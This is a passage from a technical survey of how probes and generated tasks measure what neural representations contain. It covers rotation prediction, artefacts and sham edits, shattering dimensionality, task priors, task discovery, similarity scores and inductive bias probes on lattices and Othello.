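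Rotation prediction has also become a way to measure a representation's overall quality without labels. In *SelfAugment*, Reed, Metzger and colleagues (2020) rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained a linear probe to predict the rotation. They compared its accuracy with that of a linear probe trained on human labels, across 61 networks for each of two small-image datasets (CIFAR-10 and SVHN) and 43 for ImageNet. The table gives the rank correlation between the two accuracies, which is 1 if both put the networks in the same order. It also includes two other tasks that need no labels: predicting how the four quarters of an image were shuffled, and predicting the colours of a greyscale image.

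| Task without labels | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.966 | 0.948 | 0.986 |
| Shuffled quarters | 0.919 | 0.904 | 0.881 |
| Colours | 0.612 | 0.806 | 0.627 |

Rotation accuracy on ImageNet also predicted the networks' performance on three other datasets, slightly better than accuracy on ImageNet's own labels did. For object detection on one of these datasets, the correlation was 0.968 for rotation accuracy and 0.936 for label accuracy.

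These correlations support using rotation to choose between similar networks, but give little information about what any one network contains. All the networks learned by the same method, and differed mostly in the edits used in training and in how long they trained. The ranking can also fail when two networks are close. On ImageNet, one network had a higher rotation accuracy than another (76.7% vs. 73.6%) but slightly lower accuracy on the labels (64.2% vs. 64.4%). The rotation task is also useless for images with no right way up, such as textures.

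A more powerful probe made the measure worse. When Reed and colleagues used a two-layer probe on CIFAR-10, rotation accuracy rose by 3.4 points on average, but its correlation with labelled accuracy fell from 0.966 to 0.904. They think the larger probe learns features of its own, so its score depends less on the representation.

Current encoders also retain traces of edits that people can hardly see. Ramos and colleagues tested 47 frozen image encoders by processing each photograph with a randomly chosen setting and training a linear probe to recover that setting. The settings covered six levels of JPEG compression, three of sharpening, three of resizing, and four methods of interpolation, which computes new pixel values when an image changes size. Encoders trained to match images with text did best. Some exceeded 80% accuracy on compression, sharpening and resizing, compared with 17% from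 guessing for compression and 33% for the other two. Interpolation was the hardest to recover, but the best encoders still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing.

### Artefacts and sham edits

If an encoder retains such faint traces, a probe may use them to recover a much larger edit. Rotating a photograph leaves at least three traces: the corners become blank, interpolation slightly blurs the picture, and any pattern already in the pixels turns with the content. A probe could predict the angle from any of these without using what the photograph shows.

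In *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, Woehrer (2026) trained entire networks, not just probes, to estimate the angle of rotated photographs. He avoided blank corners by cropping each photograph to the largest upright rectangle that fits inside the rotated picture. This cropping matters for some networks, since leaving the black corners in reduced one network's average error from 1.24 to 0.86 degrees, though it hardly changed another's.

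The crop left another clue to the rotation in place. JPEG files store a photograph in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which leave a faint grid that turns with the photograph. One network trained on about 117,000 photographs had an average error of 2.97 degrees. When Woehrer saved the rotated test images as JPEGs again, which lays an upright grid over the old one, the error rose to 24.13 degrees.

He confirmed the cause with images of random noise, which have no right way up. He saved them as JPEGs, rotated them and gave them to a similar network. The square grid left by JPEG compression looks the same after a quarter turn, so he counted an answer as correct if it was within 5 degrees of the true angle or of that angle plus any whole number of quarter turns. Guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time. The network was correct 12.9% of the time when the noise had no grid and 96.1% of the time when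 heavy compression had left a strong one.

In another test, Woehrer blurred away the original grid in ordinary photographs and added a new one rotated 20 degrees from the content. Two networks followed the grid in 97% of the images, but still chose the correct quarter turn in about 90%. They apparently used the content for the rough orientation and the grid for the exact angle.

The fix was to save every training image again after rotating it and to vary the interpolation method. Networks trained this way had an average error of 3.76 degrees on re-saved images, so the content alone allows fairly accurate estimates. When the grid and the content indicated different angles, at most 6% of the networks' answers followed the grid, except in networks with the least reliable type of output. Quarter turns, as in the task used by Reed and colleagues, avoid most of these problems because they need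 no interpolation and leave the grid looking the same.

These results come from networks whose weights were all trained, and a probe on a frozen representation is less able to learn such a trick. But Ramos and colleagues found that frozen encoders already contain information about compression and interpolation, so the same check is worth making for probes.

A more general check is a sham edit, which leaves the same artefact as the real edit without making the change of interest. To test for interpolation blur in a 20-degree rotation, the program can make the real edit by turning the photograph 10 degrees twice in the same direction, and the sham edit by turning it 10 degrees and then 10 degrees back. Both versions are interpolated twice and cropped to the same rectangle, but only the first ends up rotated.

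The experimenter trains a probe on real edits and unedited photographs, then tests it on sham edits. If the probe classifies them as rotated, it was relying on the artefact. Adding sham edits labelled "not rotated" to the training set prevents the probe from relying on the artefact.

A sham edit must reproduce the artefact being tested. The sham edit just described would not reproduce the clue that Woehrer found, because turning a photograph back also returns its JPEG grid to the upright position. To test for that clue, the program can leave the content upright and add a JPEG grid at 20 degrees.

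Sham edits are also possible for text. Changing "salt and pepper" to "pepper and salt" creates unusual word pairs but leaves the sentence grammatical. If a probe trained on ordinary word swaps classifies such sentences as altered, it is probably responding to rare pairs. For the reversal task, the program can swap two clauses joined by "and" when their order doesn't matter, as in "the soup was cold and the bread was stale".

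### Edits that the encoder was trained to ignore

Even with the artefacts removed, a low score on an edit-recovery task may reflect how the encoder was trained rather than a fault. Many image encoders are trained to give two edited versions of the same photograph the same representation. DINOv2 and DINOv3, two encoders from Meta, are trained partly in this way. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) lists random crops, mirror images, colour changes and blur among the edits used to train them. To the extent that such training succeeds, no probe can recover the edit from the representation.

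*seq-JEPA* (Ghaemi, Muller and Bakhtiari, 2025) measured the effect on small photographs from a dataset with 100 classes. A probe was given the representations of two edited versions of a photograph and trained to predict the difference between the settings of the two edits. The score is R², which is 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse. Three encoders trained to ignore the edits scored between 0.05 and 0.18 for colour changes and between −0.06 and 0.04 for blur. A network that received the settings of the edits during training scored 0.63 for colour changes and 0.92 for blur.

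The low-scoring encoders identified the class of the photographs with about 62% accuracy, against 58% for the high-scoring network. An overall score that rewarded the recovery of edits would have ranked these encoders below the network, even though they were better at identifying the class. The three encoders still scored between 0.39 and 0.56 for crops, although their training had also included crops. A crop removes part of the scene, so it is probably harder to ignore than blur.

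The obvious fix is to list the training edits, predict a low score for each, and report the score for every edit separately. The label-free measure used by Reed and colleagues also depends on the training edits. Theirs included rotations of up to 30 degrees but no quarter turns. A network trained to ignore quarter turns could recognise objects well and still score close to the 25% expected from guessing.

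Training with some edits can remove information about others. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisible Shortcuts* that adding colour changes, blur and conversion to greyscale during training made it much harder to recover how a photograph had been processed and which camera had taken it. When they re-compressed each training photograph with a setting chosen independently of its class, a probe could later recover JPEG settings only slightly better than by guessing. The probe became more accurate as they tied the setting more closely to the class. A low score for compression may therefore mean only that the compression setting did not help the network classify the training images.

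A low score can also mean that the representation changes with the edit in a way the probe can't read. Comparing the representations before and after the edit helps to distinguish this from a representation that ignores the edit. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) made this comparison for rotation with five image encoders. In all five, the similarity between the two representations fell as the angle grew, most steeply in DINOv2. DINOv2 clearly does not ignore rotation, so if a probe failed to recover the angle from it, the likelier explanation would be the format of the information or a weak probe.

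Another approach is to fit a linear map that predicts the representation of the edited image from that of the original. *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (2026) reports R² values for DINOv2 of 0.71 to 0.80 when the edit moves the image sideways or diagonally, 0.43 to 0.45 when it rotates the image in its own plane, and 0.27 to 0.36 when it turns the object in depth. These values suggest that shifts have a more regular effect on the representation than rotations do. But an encoder that ignored the edit would score 1, because the map could copy the original representation. Unless the representation changes, a high R² is not evidence that it registers the edit.

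## Tasks made by drawing new labels for existing data

Each computed task requires someone to think of a rule and then remove its shortcuts. An experimenter can get far more tasks by keeping the inputs and drawing new labels for them. A thousand photographs have 2^1000 binary labellings, too many to train a probe on each, so the result depends heavily on which labellings the experimenter draws and how often.

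### All the balanced splits of eight conditions

When there are very few inputs, an experimenter can try every labelling of a certain kind. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) did this with recordings from 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. Every 50 to 70 trials, the task switched without warning between two sets of rules, so the four images made eight conditions.

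A balanced split of the eight conditions puts four in each group. There are 35 such splits, half the 70 ways to choose four conditions out of eight, because choosing either group gives the same split. Three of them have an obvious meaning: which rules applied, whether the image earned a reward, and whether the monkey had to release the button. Most of the other 32 have no obvious meaning.

Bernardi and colleagues trained a linear probe on each split and tested it on held-out trials. They call the average accuracy over all 35 splits the shattering dimensionality, and guessing would give 50%. Just before the monkeys' brains could react to a new image, it was 70% in the hippocampus, and 74% and 75% in two parts of the prefrontal cortex, for the previous trial's condition. After the image appeared, it was 88% to 89% in all three areas for the current trial's condition.

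The number of splits a linear probe can separate depends on how the conditions are arranged. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (2024) gives the example of triangles and circles that are red or blue. Suppose these four conditions lie at the corners of a square, with shape along one side and colour along the other. A straight line can separate the two shapes or the two colours, but it cannot make the third balanced split, which groups red triangles with blue circles. If one corner moves out of the plane of the square, a flat boundary can make any of the three splits. A high shattering dimensionality therefore requires the conditions to spread out in many directions.

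### Separability is not meaning

For single points, the number of separable splits depends almost entirely on the number of points and the number of dimensions. *McCulloch-Pitts brains and pseudorandom functions* (2016) uses a standard result that, of the 2^m splits of m points in n dimensions, a flat boundary can separate at most

2 × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Points with no special alignment reach this limit. For eight points in three dimensions it is 2 × (1 + 7 + 21 + 35) = 128 of the 256 splits, and in seven dimensions it is all 256. With many dimensions the change is abrupt. A random split of somewhat fewer than 2n points is almost certainly separable, and a random split of somewhat more than 2n points almost certainly isn't.

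A linear probe can fit any labelling of 1,000 photographs if the representation describes each one with 1,000 numbers and the resulting vectors are linearly independent. It can usually do the same from raw pixels, since even a 64-by-64 picture has 4,096 of them. *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* (2022) proves that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, and no training, will very probably make two classes of data linearly separable. Success on random splits shows that a representation keeps its inputs apart in many directions, but not that any of those directions corresponds to a meaningful property of the inputs.

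Random labels for single photographs also can't test generalisation, because one photograph's label gives no information about another's. Control tasks use this fact to measure how much a probe can memorise. Bernardi and colleagues could test on held-out trials only because each condition occurred many times, with a slightly different neural response each time.

Manifold capacity extends the idea from single points to groups of inputs. All the photographs of one object form a cloud of points in the representation, which this literature calls a manifold. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) defines a problem in which each of P manifolds gets one of two labels at random, shared by all its points, and a flat boundary must separate the two labels. The capacity is the largest ratio P/N at which such a boundary usually exists, where N is the number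 of dimensions.

For single points the capacity is 2, matching the count above. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017) shows how far it can fall when each cloud extends in D directions. If the clouds are extremely large, a boundary avoids cutting through them only if it runs parallel to all of those directions. This uses up D dimensions for each cloud and leaves N − PD for separating them. Setting P = 2(N − PD) gives a capacity of 2/(1 + 2D). With D = 3, the number of objects that a representation of 1,000 numbers can separate therefore ranges from about 286 to 2,000, depending on the size of the clouds.

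*Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability* (2022) found that, for spherical clouds, correlations between the clouds' centres have the same effect as moving the clouds closer together, and correlations between their axes have the same effect as shrinking them.

Capacity is more informative about learning than the count for single points, because a network can raise it by gathering the photographs of each object into a smaller cloud. But to measure it, the experimenter must already know which photographs show the same object. Capacity also gives little detail about the arrangement, since *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) shows that clouds with different geometries can have the same capacity.

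### Splits that carry over to new conditions

An experimenter can find which splits are meaningful in a representation by testing the probe on conditions left out of its training. Bernardi and colleagues trained each probe on three conditions from each side of a split and tested it on the remaining two. They averaged the accuracy over all 16 ways of choosing the two test conditions and called the result cross-condition generalisation performance.

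Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, explain the idea with berries. If a representation changes with colour in the same way for every shape, a probe that learns to tell red from blue on round berries will also work on long ones. If each neuron responds only to one combination of shape and colour, the probe can classify the round berries perfectly and still fail on the long ones. They built a representation of the second kind, with five hidden factors spread over about 190 dimensions. A linear probe did well in the half of the factor space where they trained it, but much worse in the other half. The problem disappeared in a further network trained on at least five random two-way tasks, which agrees with Vafidis and colleagues' results on multi-task training.

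The two measures differed widely in the brain recordings. After the image appeared, a probe on one part of the prefrontal cortex identified which rules applied with about 90% accuracy, but its accuracy on new conditions was no better than guessing. Generalisation to new conditions can develop with practice. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026), by the end of training, a probe fitted to distinguish two contexts using one pair of colours also worked on a different pair.

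Bernardi and colleagues also tried their method on an artificial network, where they knew which splits mattered. They trained it on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether the digit was odd or even and whether it was above 4. Probes on its last hidden layer could learn all 35 splits, with an average accuracy of 96%, so ordinary accuracy could not have identified the two used in training. Only those two generalised to new digits significantly better than chance. To set the chance level, they moved the clouds for the eight digits to random positions and repeated the test many times.

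Their evidence linking this measure to behaviour is weaker. When the monkeys made mistakes, generalisation for the current rules showed statistically significant drops of 0.107, 0.069 and 0.065 in the three brain areas. Ordinary accuracy did not change significantly, but it fell by similar amounts in the two prefrontal areas (0.063 and 0.053) and its estimates were about three times as noisy, so the two measures may not really differ.

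The generalisation test also requires the experimenter to sort the inputs into conditions. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2026) does this with recorded variables, building two-way tasks from a rat's position and velocity, but an unlabelled collection of photographs has no such variables.

### Giving plausible labellings more weight

Patel and Balestriero (2025), in *taskpriors*, avoid the need for conditions by drawing labellings from what they call a task prior, a probability distribution that favours giving similar images the same label.

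They start with a linear probe that minimises squared error. Its error on a task depends only on which images share a label, not on what the labels are. This information fits in a label graph G, a table with one row and one column for each of the N images. The entry G_ij is 1 if images i and j have the same label and 0 otherwise. Patel and Balestriero prove that the lowest error the probe can reach on these images is

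constant − (1/N) Tr(GM)

Here M is a table of the same size that gives the similarity of every pair of images after the representation is centred and rescaled to have equal variance in every direction. Tr(GM) is the sum of M_ij over all pairs that share a label. The constant depends on the labels but not on the representation. A representation is therefore better for a task when images with the same label are more similar in it.

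The next step is to decide which label graphs are plausible. This requires a second table of similarities, K, which Patel and Balestriero usually take from another trained network. The probability of a graph is

P(G) ∝ exp(Tr(GK)/T)

Physicists call this a Gibbs distribution. The temperature T controls how closely the graphs follow K. At a low temperature, nearly all links join images that are similar according to K, while at a very high temperature all graphs are equally likely.

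Since Tr(GK) is a sum over pairs, the exponential is a product with one factor for each pair, so every link is an independent draw. Including the link between i and j multiplies the probability of a graph by exp(K_ij/T), and leaving it out multiplies it by 1. The probability of the link is therefore

P(G_ij = 1) = exp(K_ij/T) / (1 + exp(K_ij/T)) = σ(K_ij/T)

where σ is the standard S-shaped function. The mean and variance of a representation's score over all the graphs follow directly:

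mean = Σ M_ij σ(K_ij/T)

variance = Σ M_ij² σ(K_ij/T) (1 − σ(K_ij/T))

No probe needs training. Computation grows with the square of the number of images, so 8,192 images require a sum over about 67 million pairs.

For example, suppose there are three images, K rates images 1 and 2 as similar and image 3 as different from both, and T = 0.5. Representation A groups the images as K does, while representation B groups images 1 and 3 together.

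| Pair | K | Link probability | M for A | M for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| 1 and 3 | −1 | 0.119 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | 0.119 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. Leaving out the pairing of each image with itself, the mean scores are

A: 2 × (0.8 × 0.881 − 0.4 × 0.119 − 0.4 × 0.119) ≈ 1.22

B: 2 × (−0.4 × 0.881 + 0.8 × 0.119 − 0.4 × 0.119) ≈ −0.61

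Both representations have a variance of about 0.20. The formula treats the two orders of a pair as separate draws, and drawing each pair only once would double the variance to 0.40.

The two representations score differently only because of K. At a very high temperature, every link probability would be 0.5 and both would score 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.

### Labellings without contradictions

Links drawn independently can contradict each other. If image 1 shares a label with image 2, and image 2 with image 3, then images 1 and 3 must also share it, but the draw may omit that link. With one draw per pair, about 19% of the graphs in the three-image example contain this contradiction. For ten images, only 115,975 of the roughly 35 trillion possible graphs correspond to a way of grouping the images. With thousands of images, nearly every draw contains a contradiction unless the links are almost certain,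 so the formulas average mostly over graphs that are not tasks.

Training actual probes requires consistent labellings. Sampling them exactly from the distribution is usually too slow, so Patel and Balestriero use an approximation that labels one image at a time. The probability that an image joins a class is proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the sum of the image's similarities in K to the images already in that class.

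In the example with two classes, image 1 goes into either class. Image 2 then joins it with probability 0.881. If images 1 and 2 are together, s is −2 for image 3, which joins them with probability 0.018. If they are apart, image 3 is equally likely to join either one. Every draw corresponds to a labelling, and about 86% of draws put images 1 and 2 together and image 3 apart. However, the probabilities depend on the order in which the images are assigned. All three images end up in the same class in 1.6% of draws with this order, but in 6.0% if image 3 comes second.

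### A ranking that favours its own source

Patel and Balestriero scored a selection of image networks on 8,192 photographs from mini-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet. They took K from EfficientNet-B5. EfficientNet scored best, ahead of more recent vision transformers. Networks with higher mean scores tended to have lower variance.

They then drew two-way labellings from the same K and trained linear probes on 33 networks. Networks with higher average accuracy again tended to vary less in accuracy between tasks. The formulas' results correlated imperfectly with the probes' accuracy. One likely reason is that the experiments measure similarity by the angle between centred representations, without the rescaling to equal variance that the proof requires.

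The ranking is circular. K determines which images are likely to share a label, so a network scores well when it groups images as EfficientNet-B5 does, and EfficientNet-B5 itself does this best. For a given set of similarity values, the sum in the formula for the mean is largest when the highest values fall on the pairs with the highest link probabilities, which is always the case when K and M are the same. The probe experiment has the same problem because its labellings come from the same K.

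An appendix repeats the calculation with K taken from different networks. The mean was generally higher when K came from the network being scored, which confirms the advantage, but the variance did not show this pattern. A low variance is not a good sign by itself, since a representation that gives every pair a similarity near zero would have almost no variance.

A fairer comparison would leave out any K from the network being scored or a close relative, and check whether the order stays the same across the rest. Several sources are also easy to combine, because multiplying two task priors is equivalent to adding their tables K. This would probably reduce the bias but not remove it, since many image networks learn from the same photographs and labels.

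Patel and Balestriero also suggest building K without another network, by treating edited versions of the same photograph as similar. K then encodes the experimenter's choice of which images are equivalent. It favours representations that the edits don't change and that keep different photographs apart, but it contains no information about which photographs belong together. Whatever the source of K, a high score is evidence that the representation supports the groupings K favours, but it doesn't show whether those groupings matter.

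### Searching for labels that networks agree on

Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022), in *Task Discovery*, search for labellings that a given kind of network can learn. They train two networks on the same labels, starting from different random weights, and measure the fraction of new images on which the two give the same answer. Computing this fraction, which they call the agreement score, requires no labels for the new images.

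They tested the score on CIFAR-10, with 45,000 photographs for training and 5,000 for testing. Networks agreed much more often on tasks that split the ten classes into two groups of five than on random labels, where agreement was close to the 50% expected by chance. High accuracy guarantees high agreement, since two networks that are each 96% accurate must agree on at least 92% of the images. The reverse doesn't hold, because two networks can agree on wrong answers.

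Atanov and colleagues find new tasks by training a network to assign the labels. They train two other networks on these labels for 50 steps, measure their agreement, and adjust the labelling network to increase it. A penalty keeps the tasks different from each other. This produced 32 tasks with high agreement. On average, pairs of these tasks gave the same label to about 51% of the photographs, close to the minimum of 50%. Some tasks seemed to depend on colour, such as separating bluish photographs from orange ones. When the labelling network used a representation trained to ignore colour changes, the tasks were closer to the object classes, and in one task a label went mainly to vehicles.

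High agreement does not make a task meaningful. Labels from a network with random weights had about 85% agreement, as high as that of the tasks based on object classes. In another test, the label depended only on whether one pixel was greener than a threshold. Agreement was 98% and accuracy 96%, although a person looking at the photographs would probably see no pattern. The networks had learned the actual rule, since their accuracy hardly changed when noise replaced all the other pixels but fell to 50% when only that pixel was random.

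These labellings can still reveal what a network prefers to learn. Atanov and colleagues chose training photographs in which a discovered label correlated with the correct class, and test photographs in which the correlation was reversed. Accuracy on the ten CIFAR-10 classes was 41%, compared with 78% when the photographs were divided at random. Labels from random networks also reduced accuracy, from 59% to 29% on ImageNet and from 94% to 42% on recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities.

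The results depend on the kind of network as well as on the photographs. Across tasks based on object classes, the agreement scores of a convolutional network and a simpler fully connected network had a correlation of 0.8. The correlation fell to 0.17 when Atanov and colleagues added the tasks discovered with the convolutional network. Comparing the two networks only on object classes would have made them look much more alike.

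Tasks built from familiar classes also tend to overlap. Ramesh, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A Picture of the Space of Typical Learnable Tasks*, trained networks on six subsets of the ImageNet classes and compared their predictions at many points during training. Three dimensions preserved about 80% of the structure in the distances between 2,430 sets of predictions. Training on one task also led to surprising progress on seemingly unrelated tasks. A hundred such tasks may therefore provide far fewer than a hundred independent tests.

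Task Discovery trains whole networks, so its results do not directly show what a frozen representation contains. To test a frozen representation, one could train two linear probes on different images and check whether they agree. Training both on the same images would not work, because a standard linear probe with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution. The two probes would then agree on every image even if the labels were random.

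### Similarity scores as averages over tasks

Researchers often compare two networks using a single similarity score, without specifying a task. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) showed that several common scores are averages over many prediction tasks.

In their framework, a task z gives each input a number, and a separate linear probe predicts z from each of the two networks. Multiplying the two probes' outputs for each input and adding up the results gives a total that is large when the outputs are alike. This total equals zᵀABz, where A and B are matrices of the similarities between inputs in the first and second networks, scaled according to how the probes penalise large weights or outputs. If the numbers in z are uncorrelated and have variance 1, as with coin flips recorded as +1 and −1, the average total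 over all tasks is Tr(AB).

Scaling Tr(AB) so that identical networks score 1 gives a familiar score that depends on the penalty. Penalising the size of the weights gives linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used measure. Penalising the size of the outputs gives the average squared correlation from canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the directions in two representations that match best.

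These scores can hide important differences because they average over random labels. Suppose two networks each have 100 dimensions, share 99 of them exactly, and have nothing in common in the last one. Their CCA score is 0.99. But if the last dimension of the first network holds the position of an object, a linear probe can read the position from that network but not from the other.

Linear CKA can hide even more, because it gives extra weight to directions with high variance. If a direction shared by both networks has a tenth of the variance of another, it contributes only a hundredth as much to Tr(AB), however important its content.

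Harvey and colleagues also derive formulas for the tasks on which the two probes' outputs are most and least alike. The least-alike task is a flawed way to find hidden differences between networks. When there are more inputs than dimensions, some labelling is unreadable from either network, so even two identical networks score zero for similarity. The largest difference between the probes' outputs would be more informative, since it is zero for identical networks.

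The average can also be over tasks whose numbers are correlated between inputs, instead of over random labels. Harvey and colleagues' formula then becomes Tr(ACB), where C is the table of those correlations. An experimenter could choose C so that images likely to share a label have correlated numbers, much as Patel and Balestriero do with K. The score would then give more weight to plausible tasks, but it would also depend on how the experimenter chose C.

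## Tasks built from a hypothesis about hidden state

The remaining source of answers is a hypothesised state, such as the board position that a sequence of Othello moves leads to. An experimenter can build many tasks that depend only on this state, even without knowing whether a network represents it. They can then examine how the network generalises when it learns these tasks.

### States defined by their futures

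One way to define a state is by what can follow it, so that two histories share a state if exactly the same continuations are possible after both. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, applies this definition to machines that read a sequence one symbol at a time and accept or reject it. A machine with finitely many states can accept the right sequences and reject the rest exactly when the definition sorts all histories into finitely many groups, and the smallest such machine has one state for each group.

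Vafa and colleagues use a simple example they call a lattice. An agent starts at the left end of a line of five positions. Each symbol moves it one step left (L), one step right (R) or not at all. Moves off either end are illegal. The histories R and RRL both lead to position 2, so the same continuations are legal after both. Positions 2 and 3 allow the same single moves, but LL is legal from position 3 and illegal from position 2. For every pair of positions, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other, so the definition recovers all five positions from the legal sequences alone. Looking only one move ahead would give three groups, because positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow every move.

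If the future involves chance, two histories share a state when each continuation has the same probability after both. Predictive state representations build on this idea by describing the current state with the probabilities of a set of future observations. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) lists them among the established methods for learning how a system changes over time.

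This definition ignores anything that never affects the future. Two full Othello boards have the same future because no moves remain, even if black won on one and white on the other. A planet's mass hardly changes its path around a much heavier sun, although it does change the force between them. A postulated state can therefore include distinctions that have little or no effect on the sequences, and training a network only to predict sequences does little to make it learn them.

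An obvious test is to compare the continuations that a network treats as possible. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) counts a network as having recovered a finite machine if it gives positive probability to exactly the sequences that the machine allows. Language models give every sequence at least a tiny probability, so a practical test needs a threshold. Vafa and colleagues ran such a test in 2024 on transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. They took two partial routes that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination, sampled 30 continuations of one from the network, and checked whether the network also gave these continuations a high enough probability after the other. Even their most accurate network often failed this test.

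*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) re-examined that network and found that its errors arose during long and unusual continuations, not from confusing the intersections. In all 146 pairs of routes inspected, 94 of which had failed the test, the network's activations identified the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. Moving the destination farther away lowered the score from 0.983 to 0.167, although the activations still identified the shared intersection 99.8% of the time. A network can therefore represent the right state and still fail a test based on the continuations it generates.

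### Random functions of state

Vafa and colleagues introduced the inductive bias probe in 2025. It does not require the network to generate continuations. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to fill the gaps in limited data in one way rather than another. Every learner needs one, since no learner beats any other on unseen inputs when all possible labellings are equally likely. The name can be confusing because this method trains the network further, whereas an ordinary probe reads a frozen representation.

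The experimenter postulates a state map φ that assigns each input x a state φ(x). In the simplest version, there are finitely many states, and each gets a random label of 0 or 1. The experimenter labels 100 inputs by their states, fine-tunes a copy of the network on them, and records its predictions for other inputs. Vafa and colleagues repeated this with 100 such datasets, starting from the original network each time.

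Accuracy would be a poor measure here. If a state does not appear among the 100 examples, either label for it is compatible with the hypothesis. Vafa and colleagues instead compare the predictions for pairs of inputs. Let m_D(x) be the prediction for x after fine-tuning on dataset D. The two scores are

R-IB = P(m_D(x_i) = m_D(x_j) | φ(x_i) = φ(x_j))

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x_i) = m_D(x_j) | φ(x_i) ≠ φ(x_j))

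where the probabilities are over random pairs of inputs and random datasets. R-IB measures whether the network respects states by treating inputs in the same state alike. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes states. Both are necessary, because a network that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ share a state, x₃ is in a different one, and the network makes these predictions after fine-tuning on four datasets:

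| Input | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The predictions for x₁ and x₂ agree on three of the four datasets, so R-IB is 0.75. Those for x₁ and x₃ agree on two, and those for x₂ and x₃ agree on one. The average agreement between different states is therefore 3/8, so D-IB is 1 − 3/8 = 0.625.

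An oracle (a learner with access to the true states) would always treat x₁ and x₂ alike, so its R-IB would be 1. But its D-IB would average about 0.5, because the labels of different states are set by independent coin flips and agree half the time. The D-IB in the example exceeds 0.5 only because the example has so few datasets.

The published results must therefore use a different scale. Their caption describes 1 as perfect and 0 as uninformative, and they include a D-IB of 0.990. Unscaled yes-or-no answers could not produce this, since at least two of any three states must have the same answer. With many states, only about half of all pairs can differ. An appendix mentions rescaling but gives no formula, and it describes 0 as perfect and 1 as random guessing, which contradicts the caption. The simplest formulas that fit the caption are

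published R-IB = 2 × raw R-IB − 1

published D-IB = 2 × raw D-IB

On this scale the oracle scores 1 on both measures. Independent coin flips give an R-IB of 0 and a D-IB of 1, while a constant answer gives an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0. If these are the right formulas, a published R-IB of 0.70 means the network treats inputs in the same state alike about 85% of the time.

### Results on lattices and Othello

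Vafa and colleagues tested five kinds of sequence network: a plain recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM (a recurrent network with a better memory), a transformer, and two newer designs, Mamba and Mamba-2. They trained each kind to predict the next symbol, using 10 million symbols for the lattice and 20 million games for Othello. The networks' top prediction was always legal on the lattice and legal at least 99.2% of the time in Othello. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks that started from random weights.

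The table gives the published scores, with the untrained network before the arrow and the trained one after it.

| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
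| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.785 → 0.864 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 |

On the lattice with five positions, training clearly moved the networks towards the postulated states, although the transformer gained least. Scores were higher with fewer positions.

The Othello results are harder to interpret. Training lowered D-IB for all five networks. The transformer's R-IB was 0.708 before training and 0.703 after, a difference well within the margin of error. By these measures, a transformer trained on 20 million games showed no stronger tendency to generalise by board position than one with random weights.

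Part of the reason may be that Othello players never remove tiles. Two sequences can reach the same board only if they contain the same moves in a different order, so a network that ignored order would always treat them alike. A transformer with random weights attends almost evenly to all its inputs, so it is partly insensitive to order. Vafa and colleagues recognised a related problem and used only openings that were reorderings of the same ten moves, so that a network could not tell them apart by which moves they contained. However, they also tested on the shorter sequences that begin these openings. A network can tell a four-move sequence from a seven-move one without tracking the board, so comparing moves without regard to order probably still helped with many pairs.

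The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. On Othello, the trained transformer had an R-IB of 0.862 and a D-IB of 0.363 with 10 examples per dataset, but 0.578 and 0.853 with 500. With few examples, the networks apparently tend to give the same answer to everything, which raises R-IB and lowers D-IB. It is therefore safer to compare two networks fine-tuned on the same number of examples than to interpret one network's scores alone.

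### Whether the scores predict transfer

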